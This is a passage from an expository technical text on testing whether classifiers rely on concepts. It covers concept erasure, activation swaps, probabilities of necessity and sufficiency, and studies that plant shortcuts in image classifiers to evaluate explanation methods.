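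He and colleagues developed their method to protect patients' privacy, but it should also reduce false alarms in tests of grounding. However, it accounts for only the class as a confounder. If ink markings accompany larger moles within the melanoma class, the direction for ink will still include size.

LEACE can also remove too little. In the earlier example of four animals at the corners of a square, the striped and unstriped groups already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing, even though a curved boundary can separate the two groups.

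Later methods hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers as well, but they also remove some useful information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured this loss by removing concepts gradually. Their method preserved more useful information in more capable models, whose activations kept concepts better separated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong removal often means deleting a large part of the activation space. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), features independent of the concept survived almost perfectly, while a feature linked to it degraded more as the link grew stronger.

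More thorough removal doesn't solve the naming problem. Orientation predicts the colour of nine bars in ten, so a method that removes everything that predicts colour must also remove some information about orientation. A drop in accuracy would be even weaker evidence that the classifier used colour.

### Compensation after removal

Removal can also understate how much a network uses a concept. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the information about stripes, p and q, and the zebra logit is max(p, q). When both equal 1, removing either copy leaves the logit at 1, and only removing both lowers it. A later layer can also rebuild the removed concept from the remaining information.

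Elazar and colleagues found signs of such rebuilding in BERT. They removed the broad part of speech from one layer and trained new linear classifiers to predict it from the layers after it. The classifiers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was at any of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was at a later layer. The rebuilt information could have come from nonlinear traces in the edited activations or from the special markers in the text, which they had left unedited. This doesn't prove that the network uses the property, but because the property can become readable again, a small effect from removing it at an early layer is poor evidence that the network doesn't need it.

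*LEACE* addresses this by removing the property at every layer in turn, computing each edit from activations that the earlier edits changed. This experiment measured how many bits a language model needs per byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | No removal | Random removal | LEACE | An older method, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
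| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing parts of speech clearly did more harm than random removal. But the result again depends strongly on the method, and damage to correlated features can accumulate over dozens of layers. The paper doesn't compare removal at one layer with removal at all layers in the same language model, so the table doesn't show how much compensation there was.

A classifier can also compensate for an edit when it is retrained. One classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies recognised those professions at different rates for men and women. LEACE reduced a measure of this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier's last step on the edited activations raised it again to 0.158.

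### Swapping activations between inputs

A swap replaces activations with values that the network produced for a real input, so the tester doesn't have to decide what "no stripes" should look like inside a layer. Swaps can also test whether a simple algorithm correctly describes how the network computes its output, which is a more detailed claim than that a concept matters. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory for checking this. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

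An example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the 4 in the first calculation with the intermediate sum from the second should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14.

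The analyst then guesses which activations hold the intermediate sum, copies them from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, and lets the network finish. This swap is called an interchange intervention. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. If the output stays at 9, those activations don't play the role of the intermediate sum, although others might. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can add every set of numbers correctly and still score badly if it uses a different method.

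Geiger and colleagues apply the test to a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They built a small network by hand to compare the shapes in each pair and then compare the two results, and it matched that algorithm under every swap they defined. In a network that learned the task from examples, the weights did not show how it solved the task, but a learned rotation of the activations revealed directions that play the roles of the two comparisons.

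For the zebra classifier, the algorithm might be "zebra if the animal has the shape of a horse and has stripes". Copying the activations thought to represent stripes from a tiger into a photograph of a white horse should then change the output to "zebra", while copying them from a lion should not. These results would be stronger evidence of grounding than a positive slope, because they would show that the classifier uses the same activations to represent stripes on different animals.

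A swap still gives the wrong answer if the direction is mislabeled. For example, copying "red" along (0.62, 0.78) from a red horizontal bar to a green one changes the logit from 1 to 1.49, but actually repainting the green bar red would leave it at 1.

### Pathways that the network does not normally use

Swapping part of a network's activations can change the output as predicted and still be misleading, because the swap can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion.

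Swapping activations along a direction can change a logit even when the concept has no effect on it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for striped animals and 0 for others, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every photograph, and the zebra logit equals it. Stripes therefore have no effect on the logit. Now suppose we replace a plain animal's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with a striped animal's. The striped animal's activations are (1, 0), so the plain animal's change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the logit rises from 0 to 0.5. This happens because the swap converts part of the difference in the first activation into a change in the second, which no photograph activates.

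An analyst might choose this direction because swapping along it has a larger effect than swapping along any other direction in this layer. A CAV computed by subtracting averages would instead be (1, 0), and both its sensitivity and the effect of swapping along it would correctly be zero.

Swapping the whole layer reveals the problem here, because replacing (0, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the logit at 0. If two photographs differ only in their stripes and swapping the whole layer doesn't change the logit, then a change caused by swapping one direction can't be the effect of the stripes. The second activation might vary for other photographs, so the network may normally use its pathway for those. But defending the one-direction swap on that basis would require finding photographs in which stripes change the second activation.

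### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction also depends on how the analyst maps the algorithm's variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In that case, we would learn nothing about a network from the fact that it passed the test.

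The bar classifier ignores colour, but an algorithm that uses colour can give the right answer for every bar. The algorithm first computes two variables, the bar's colour and whether the bar is "typical", meaning red and horizontal or green and vertical. It then answers "horizontal" for typical red bars and untypical green ones, and "vertical" for the rest.

If the algorithm's colour changes from red to green for a typical bar, its answer changes from "horizontal" to "vertical". An unrestricted mapping can match this step to changing the network's activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), because a typical green bar is vertical. The network's answer changes in the same way because the mapping changes the orientation whenever it changes the "colour". The match is perfect for every bar and both variables, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent even though the network doesn't use colour.

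Most researchers restrict the mapping to linear functions, which cannot represent "typical" here. The restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks store features along directions, but the square of four animals shows that this need not be true. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the restriction there is no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Testing on new inputs would catch a mapping that had only memorised examples, but the false mapping for the bars would pass.

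Deriving the mapping from pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept is a better safeguard for a test of grounding. Repainting a bar changes only the second activation, so an analyst who has seen repainted bars couldn't match "colour" to a change in both. In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes this for concepts such as a respectful tone. The analyst collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in tone, subtracts one text's activations from the other's in each pair, and looks for a few directions that account for most of the differences.

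Sood's procedure can also reject a concept if the differences don't concentrate in a few directions, if two halves of the data give different directions, or if movement along the directions doesn't follow the change in tone. It also checks whether the directions track the length or topic of the text. When the directions pass, Sood describes the resulting effect as local and dependent on the model that produced the activations, rather than as the effect of respect in general. This approach again requires edited inputs, but only enough to find the directions.

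### What makes a direction effective

Shafran and Geva investigated why some directions that represent a concept change a language model's output and others don't. They measured how much a direction raises the total probability of words that express the concept. For a small step, the effect is the product of three factors:

effect = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the step changes the model's output in any way. Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability the model already gives the concept's words. It is 0.01 when p is 0.0001 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. Alignment is the correlation between the change in each word's logit and whether that word expresses the concept, so it can be negative.

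They tested 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of text. Compared with cases in which capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of adding a concept's direction by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept's words less likely. In one example, the model had to recall the colour of a box after reading that box A was blue and box B green. Adding the direction for "green" at the word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the end of the text. Capacity was more than three times higher at the end, but alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green".

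The best direction for a concept also differed between passages. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another passage had at most 40 percent of the alignment of the best direction for the passage being tested. An intervention that works on one input is therefore weak evidence about other inputs.

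Linear classifiers often found directions with little effect, so Shafran and Geva trained new ones restricted to high-capacity directions. This raised the median steering score by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

This is more useful for controlling a model than for testing whether a prediction is grounded. The experiments measured whether a model expresses a concept, not whether it uses the concept to decide something else. Choosing directions for their capacity also makes an effect on the output more likely from the start. Capacity depends on what the later layers would do with a change, not on whether any input causes it. In the example of the unused pathway, the second activation has all the capacity, although stripes never affect it.

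## Necessary, sufficient and contributing concepts

Even if editing a photograph or swapping activations shows that a concept affects a classifier's output, the argument for grounding still depends on its fourth premise, that having an effect is enough for grounding. That premise is doubtful for the earlier photograph, where the stripes affected the zebra logit but not the classifier's answer.

### Red or a ladder

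Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, separates two things people mean by a cause. A cause is necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it. It is sufficient if adding it would have produced the effect where both were absent. For a concept C and a classifier that answers yes (f = 1) or no (f = 0), the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are:

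PN = P(f would be 0 under do(C = 0), given that C = 1 and f = 1)

PS = P(f would be 1 under do(C = 1), given that C = 0 and f = 0)

CaCE uses the same two interventions but averages over all images. PN covers only images that contain the concept and get a yes answer, and PS covers only images that lack the concept and get a no answer.

A hypothetical classifier outputs "fire engine" if a photograph contains red or a ladder. Ladders appear in 900 of 1,000 photographs, independently of red.

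| | Ladder | No ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 450 | 50 |
| Not red | 450 | 50 |

If every photograph contained red, the classifier would answer "fire engine" for all 1,000. If none contained red, it would give that answer only for the 900 with ladders. The average effect of red is therefore 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. All 500 red photographs get the answer "fire engine", but only the 50 without a ladder would lose it if the red were removed, so PN is also 0.1. The classifier rejects only the 50 photographs with neither red nor a ladder. Adding red would change its answer for all of them, so PS is 1.0.

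Changing the rule or the share of photographs with ladders gives other combinations.

| Rule | Photographs with a ladder | Average effect of red | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or a ladder | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Red or a ladder | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Red and a ladder | 90% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Red and a ladder | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A concept with an average effect of 0.1 can thus be always sufficient but seldom necessary, or always necessary but seldom sufficient. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses this difference to explain why people blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. Both were necessary for the fire, but striking a match is nearly always sufficient because oxygen is nearly always present, whereas adding oxygen to a room seldom starts a fire.

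The "or" rule also has a PN of 0.1 in one collection of photographs and 0.9 in another, even though the classifier is the same. Pearl proves that adding independent alternative causes does not change PS, but PS is sensitive to obstacles. If the classifier also rejected a random half of all photographs as blurred, the PN of red would stay at 0.1 in the collection where ladders are common, but its PS would fall from 1.0 to 0.09.

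### Redundant cues and opposite effects

When two cues always occur together, neither may be necessary. Pearl's example is a firing squad of two perfect marksmen who shoot only on the captain's order. The prisoner would have died without the first man's shot, so that shot's probability of necessity (PN) is 0, although its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1. Suppose half the photographs contain both red and a ladder and the other half contain neither. Under the "or" rule, removing either one alone never changes the answer, so an analyst who removed one concept at a time would conclude that the classifier uses neither. The average effect of red would be 0.5, because the answer would be "yes" for every photograph if red were present in all of them, and for the half with ladders if red were absent from all of them.

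Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In Pearl's betting game, a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing a fair coin toss. Betting on heads does not change the chance of winning, but a player who won by betting on heads would have lost by betting on tails. Likewise, the earlier classifier of red horizontal and green vertical bars had a CaCE of 0, but its PN and PS are both 1 because repainting any bar reverses the prediction.

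Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much an experiment that measures only averages can reveal about PN. Let P₁ and P₀ be the shares of yes answers under do(C = 1) and do(C = 0). If nothing confounds the concept with the output, then

max(0, P₁ − P₀) / P₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁

For the fire engines, P₁ is 1.0 and P₀ is 0.9, so both limits are 0.1. For the bars, both shares are 0.5, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Medical researchers must accept such limits because a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. But anyone who can repaint a bar can run the classifier on both versions and count how many predictions reverse.

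### Explaining one prediction and explaining a class

For a single photograph and a deterministic classifier, red is either necessary for the answer "fire engine" or not. It is necessary exactly when the photograph has no ladder. The PN of 0.1 is the share of red photographs for which red is necessary.

PS is harder to apply to a photograph that the classifier already calls a fire engine, because it is defined only for photographs that the classifier labels as something else. For such cases, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers another test of sufficiency, which holds one feature fixed, varies all the others and counts how often the output changes. Red passes this test under the "or" rule, because the output stays the same whatever happens to the ladder, but fails under the "and" rule.

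The PS of 1.0 does explain the classifier's rejections. For a concept that is either present or absent, the PS of its presence for "fire engine" equals the PN of its absence for "not a fire engine". This classifier's rejections therefore always depend on the absence of red, although few of its positive answers depend on the presence of red. The claim that "the classifier relies on red" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

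### Sufficiency for classifiers of faces

Bjøru and colleagues make PS the basis of a general framework with three components:

- the classifier to be explained
- a map that turns concepts, plus everything else in the picture, into an image
- a causal model of how the concepts affect one another

To explain the classifier's prediction for one photograph, the method sets a concept to a new value and keeps the concepts that this change cannot affect as they were. For the concepts that the change can affect, the causal model gives the probability of each combination of values, given what the photograph shows. The map produces an image for each combination, and the classifier classifies it. PS is the total probability of the combinations for which the prediction changes. For a group of photographs, PS is the average of the values for each photograph.

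They applied this to an age classifier, using StarGAN as the map. The table gives the probability that a change would turn the classifier's answer from "young" to "old".

| Change | PS |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove make-up | 0.000 |

The figure of 0.972 mostly confirms that the classifier recognises age. It doesn't show which visible signs the classifier uses, because making someone look old can change the skin as well as the hair. Glasses alone were almost never sufficient, but grey hair was sufficient for 81 percent of the men who wore glasses and 56 percent of those who did not. Glasses may therefore contribute when combined with grey hair. But only 43 men wore them, and those men may have looked older in other ways. Adding both glasses and grey hair to the men without glasses would help separate these explanations.

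A second classifier, which rates attractiveness, shows how PS differs from a TCAV score. Among young people rated unattractive, making a big nose smaller was enough to change the rating for 57 percent of women but only 15 percent of men. The TCAV scores were almost equal, at 0.745 for women and 0.714 for men. Both results could be right, since a logit that starts to rise counts toward the TCAV score even if the rating doesn't change, but PS counts only changed ratings.

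The answers also depend on the assumed causal model. The age classifier rated one woman as young, and still did when StarGAN made her old without grey hair or glasses. When StarGAN also added either of these, the classifier rated her as old. The PS of being old is therefore the probability that she would have grey hair or glasses if she were old. For the same classifier and generated images, Bjøru and colleagues' causal model gives a PS of 0.121, while treating the concepts as independent gives 0, because making her old then doesn't change her hair or glasses.

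The estimate of 0.121 reflects a collection of celebrity photographs in which grey hair is rare. Under the model, only about 7 percent of women would turn grey with age. In a population where more old women have grey hair, the estimate for the same classifier would be higher. Bjøru and colleagues also computed the range of estimates across all causal models that fit their data and causal graph. The range here was 0.121 to 0.138, but they warn that for rare observations it can run from 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well could then give opposite explanations of the same prediction.

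The choice of concepts also matters. Bjøru and colleagues started with 40 labelled attributes and kept those that correlated most with the label the classifier was trained to predict. A classifier could rely on an attribute they left out, or on something unlabelled, such as the lighting. They computed only the probability of sufficiency (PS) and left the probability of necessity (PN) for later work, though *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) had already used both for attributes of images.

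### Necessity and sufficiency without intervention

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, test necessity and sufficiency without editing anything. They copy the later layers of a network and retrain the copy to recognise a concept, while the earlier layers stay fixed. They then run the original and the copy on a sample of unlabelled images. If the copy detects the concept "clinic" in nearly every image that the original classifies as "doctor", the concept gets a high necessity score. If the original classifies nearly every "clinic" image as "doctor", the concept gets a high sufficiency score. Two further scores cover cases in which the concept and the class never occur together, or in which at least one is always present.

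They tested this on networks trained to recognise dogs and cats in photographs with captions. When the captions always matched the animal, the caption "dog" had a necessity score of 98 percent for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, all four scores were low. For the caption "cat" and the class "dog", the score for never occurring together was close to 1, but the slopes TCAV uses were positive for every image in the sample. This would give "cat" a TCAV score of 1 for the class "dog", although the caption should count against that class. The sample included both animals with each caption, so this result is better evidence of an effect than one from a sample in which captions and animals always match.

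In general, however, the scores measure co-occurrence. On the lopsided bars, red would score high for both necessity and sufficiency, even though the orientation classifier does not use colour. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili write that their analysis will detect when a network does not use a concept present in a layer, but it would not detect that the classifier ignores red here.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) also departs from Pearl's definitions. It defines PS as the share of inputs with the factor that get the outcome, and PN as the share of inputs with the outcome that have the factor, and compares these to a classifier's precision and recall. On the lopsided bars, both are 0.9 for red, while Pearl's PN and PS are 0. Readers therefore need to know which definition is being used when a concept is called "necessary".

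### Concepts that contribute as part of a set

When a photograph contains both red and a ladder, neither is necessary for the answer under the "or" rule, but both can still be causes of it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) takes up the intuition that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under the "or" rule, red alone is a sufficient set, and removing red leaves nothing in it, so red is a cause of the answer. The same reasoning applies to the ladder. Under the "and" rule, only the pair is sufficient, and each concept is a necessary element of it.

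Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two kinds of such sets in image classifiers. The first is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase all the other concepts on their list. The second is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the fire engine with a ladder, {red} and {ladder} are each sets of the first kind, and {red, ladder} is the only set of the second kind. Testing sets of concepts reveals the redundancy that removing one concept at a time misses.

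With vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, they often found hundreds of sets per image. The number of sets depended heavily on how they erased concepts. For correctly classified cars, the same search found an average of 1,602 smallest sets that change the prediction with one erasure method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with a third method. Ten or fewer sets usually covered every image in a group, and the most common sets mostly recurred in a separate half of the images. This makes the sets less likely to be accidents of sampling, but it doesn't rule out misnamed directions, which would also recur.

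Some of the concepts look misnamed. The most common explanations for one classifier's correct answer "annual crop" on satellite photographs included "fairy" and "coal", and those for "ship" included the set "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". Canizales and colleagues took their concept vectors from a separate network that relates images to text. They suggest that poor translation between the two networks, rather than odd reasoning, may explain why one type of classifier had so many implausible results. They also assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer. This assumption holds for "red or a ladder" but fails for the classifier of red horizontal and green vertical bars.

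Other researchers look for smallest sufficient sets without starting from named concepts. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds these sets among a network's internal features and displays them as a heat map. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) divide the image itself into sufficient and necessary parts and find that the patterns of these parts differ between classifiers.

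### Whether the list of concepts is complete

A list of concepts may include one with a small effect and omit the one that matters most. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) raises this worry about concept explanations in general. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had proposed a completeness score to address it. The score measures how accurately a small extra network and the classifier's own later layers can recover the classifier's predictions from the concepts alone.

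Completeness is a property of the whole list of concepts. In the fire engine example, always guessing "fire engine" matches the classifier's answer for 95 percent of the photographs. Knowing only whether a photograph is red, or only whether it has a ladder, does not improve on this, but knowing both gives 100 percent. An analyst who had listed red but not ladders would see from the remaining 5 percent that the list was missing something.

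A high score is weaker evidence, because the listed concepts may merely accompany the ones that the classifier uses. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for one yes-or-no concept and outputs of +1 or −1, the main term of the score is

½ + ½ Σ |average output given c| × P(c)

where the sum covers the concept's two values. For the lopsided bars, the average output is 0.8 for red and −0.8 for green, so the result is 0.9. Colour alone recovers 90 percent of the answers of a classifier that does not use it.

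Canizales and colleagues' results also depend on whether the list of concepts is complete. Their own erasure method removes the listed concepts' directions and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, so a "sufficient" set is sufficient only together with everything the list omits.

Newer work tries to omit fewer concepts. *OCCAM* (2026) proposes concepts for each image without a fixed list, removes them from the image and records how the scores change. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove that if the concepts an algorithm discovers in a layer can be used to rebuild that layer's activations with little error, the loss in reproducing the classifier's output is also limited. But people still have to interpret the discovered concepts.

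### A looser and a stricter standard

The loosest standard requires only that a concept change the prediction in at least one case. Pearl calls an event a producer of an outcome if, in at least one context, switching the event on also switches the outcome on. This standard suits an auditor who checks whether an applicant's sex affects a hiring model, since even one changed decision in a thousand may be unlawful. It is too weak for grounding, however. Trained networks tend to keep small leftover weights, and even these could meet the standard, since some photograph will usually lie close enough to the decision boundary for a tiny effect to change the prediction.

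A stricter standard could require that the effect pass through a representation of the concept. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) cannot test this, because they depend only on inputs and outputs. Pearl illustrates the limit with two switches, either of which turns on a light. When the first is on, it also disconnects the second. With both on, people would say that the first switch turned on the light, although PN and PS are the same for both switches.

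How a classifier reaches a prediction matters because it affects what the classifier predicts on new inputs. Suppose a network outputs "zebra" for anything shaped like a horse unless it detects a plain coat. In photographs of zebras and plain horses, stripes are both necessary and sufficient for that output. But the network has no representation of stripes, and it would also output "zebra" for a spotted horse. A test set without spotted horses would not reveal this. An analyst could detect it by replacing the stripes with spots, or by swapping the activations that supposedly represent stripes.

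Requiring a concept to be necessary for most predictions would be a mistake, though. A reliable classifier should recognise a fire engine from several cues, so it still works when mud covers the paint. This redundancy lowers the PN of each cue, so requiring a high PN would favour classifiers that fail when one cue is missing.

The fourth premise is therefore true only if "grounded" is read loosely. For most purposes, it is more useful to state what the classifier does and where any figure applies, as in "Red is enough for this classifier to answer 'fire engine', and in this collection a tenth of its answers for red photographs depend on it."

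## Finding reliance that nobody suspected

An auditor can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Suppose an engineer is auditing a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. She can use TCAV to measure the network's sensitivity to narrowed joints, bone spurs and any other concept she can illustrate with pictures, but TCAV will not reveal the reliance on the tag unless she collects pictures of tags.

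In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues use a case like this to ask whether post-hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. The team included Been Kim, who had introduced TCAV.

### Planting a shortcut

The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, they added the same signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the children who had not reached puberty.

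Adebayo and colleagues then checked that the network had taken the shortcut. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then measured the share that the network reassigned to the marked class. Pearl calls this share the probability of sufficiency. They classified networks with a share above 0.85 as relying on the signal, and networks with a share below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal. They concede that a normal network could still rely on a signal they had not planted.

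They compared three kinds of explanation:

- heat maps of important pixels, such as saliency maps
- TCAV scores, for the planted signals and for ordinary concepts such as the wrist and finger joints that radiologists inspect
- rankings of the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a test image

Each kind of explanation was tested in three ways. The first test checked whether the explanation of a network that relies on the signal points to it when the user knows the signal. The second checked whether relying and normal networks produce different explanations when the user doesn't know the signal and has only images without it. The third checked whether the explanation of a normal network wrongly suggests reliance when the signal is present.

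### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

When the researchers included the planted signal among the concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted signal and normal networks, whichever signal was used. A network could therefore estimate a child's development from a hospital tag and still have ordinary scores for the wrist and finger joints.

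This may be because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so it would miss a network that had learned the tag and responded only weakly to the finger joints. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities might have revealed more.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps, but this is harder to assess. They count it as a bad sign when normal networks and networks that rely on the signal produce similar explanations, and their test found no significant difference between the two for the tag. Yet they read this result, together with a comparison of average scores, as showing that the normal networks did not rely on the signal. Rane and colleagues' later test with the microscope lens suggests that TCAV does give false alarms.

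The evidence that heat maps produce false alarms is clearer. The table shows how similar the simplest kind of heat map was to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dog images, the map highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not rely on it than when it did. Rankings of training images helped only if the user already knew to choose a test image with the signal. They could also falsely reassure the user, because more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class when the network relied on the signal.

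### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Relying network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relying network, warning |
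|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group to reject the network that relied on the shortcut was the one that had been warned about the shortcut and saw TCAV scores. Its median rating was below the neutral 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know about the shortcut.

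The medians support a slightly more favourable reading. Even without a warning, people who saw TCAV scores or heat maps rated the relying network one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated them equally. Among people who saw TCAV scores, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, so the difference stayed the same. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general, rather than better at telling the two networks apart. But a median rating of 3 would not have stopped anyone from using the relying network.

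### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people don't notice it. They first criticised the earlier measures, reporting that in their own simple test the similarity measure for heat maps gave 1.00 to perfect maps and 0.97 to pure noise.

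They trained a classifier, in place of a human reader, to judge from an explanation whether the network being explained relied on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and held back 30 of each kind for testing. The images showed simple shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

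| Explanation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on images without the shortcut, from unaffected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–100% | 59–100% |
| Influential training images | 68–89% | 62–86% |
| Extracted concepts | 57–74% | 56–65% |

On one of the two datasets, the classifier almost perfectly identified the networks that relied on the shortcut, using heat maps of images that had nothing to do with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person could have used.

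The concept-based method did worst, though it was not TCAV. It predicts from a network's activations which concepts an image contains, so it doesn't measure how the output responds to them. More importantly, the classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that shortcut was already known. The engineer with the knee X-rays could not build such a training set without first thinking of the tag. The experiments did not test whether a classifier trained on some shortcuts can recognise networks that rely on others, which is what she would need.

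### Letting the explanations suggest a concept

An auditor can also let a program propose concepts. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted signals. Segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Another method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups images by the similarity of their heat maps. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright notice in the corner, the two kinds of heat map should form separate groups. A person then looks at each group and works out what the network is using.

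*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests SpRAy under difficult conditions, with five kinds of image.

| Images | What should decide the class | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Faces, smiling or not | Mouth | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Faces, blond or not | Hair | Gender |
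| Tissue, with or without cancer | Cells | Tint typical of one hospital |
| Ovarian follicles, early or growing | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

The follicles had a natural correlation between size and class. For each of the other four, the researchers made two versions, each with 1,000 images split between training and validation. In the symmetric version, 98 percent of one class and 2 percent of the other had the shortcut. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2 percent of the other had it. The smallest groups therefore contained eight training images and two validation images.

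Ordinary validation did not expose the problem. On the symmetric squares, the network classified 97.5 percent of the validation images correctly, because those images had the same correlation as the training images. Its accuracy was 51 percent on a balanced test set and 2 percent in the worst group, where the background pointed to the wrong class.

SpRAy grouped the squares almost perfectly by background. It did much worse on the watermarks, and of the 30 unsmiling faces it labelled as having a strong watermark, only 6 had one. It found no usable grouping by gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers tried many settings, plotted the heat maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

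In two of the failures, SpRAy grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and some faces by background colour. The researchers had planted neither feature, but the bar appeared in only one class, and they suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample. These are useful leads for an auditor, who could paste the bar into other images to see whether the network's answers change. The researchers left these shortcuts for later work.

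A counterfactual explainer can also suggest features that a network may rely on. It changes an image as little as possible until the network's prediction changes, and a person looks at what is different. For one unsmiling face, the explainer made the watermark bolder and did not change the mouth. A person had to notice this change but did not have to suggest the watermark in advance. Examining the changes was harder with the tissue images because the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether the altered cells were realistic.

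### Correcting the network

Once an auditor suspects a shortcut, they can try to remove it. The study compares five correction methods, two of which use CAVs:

- P-ClArC gives every image the same amount of the shortcut's direction, then retrains the later layers.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its concept sensitivity to the shortcut.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactual images to the training set when a teacher judges that their true class has not changed.
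- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with many errors.
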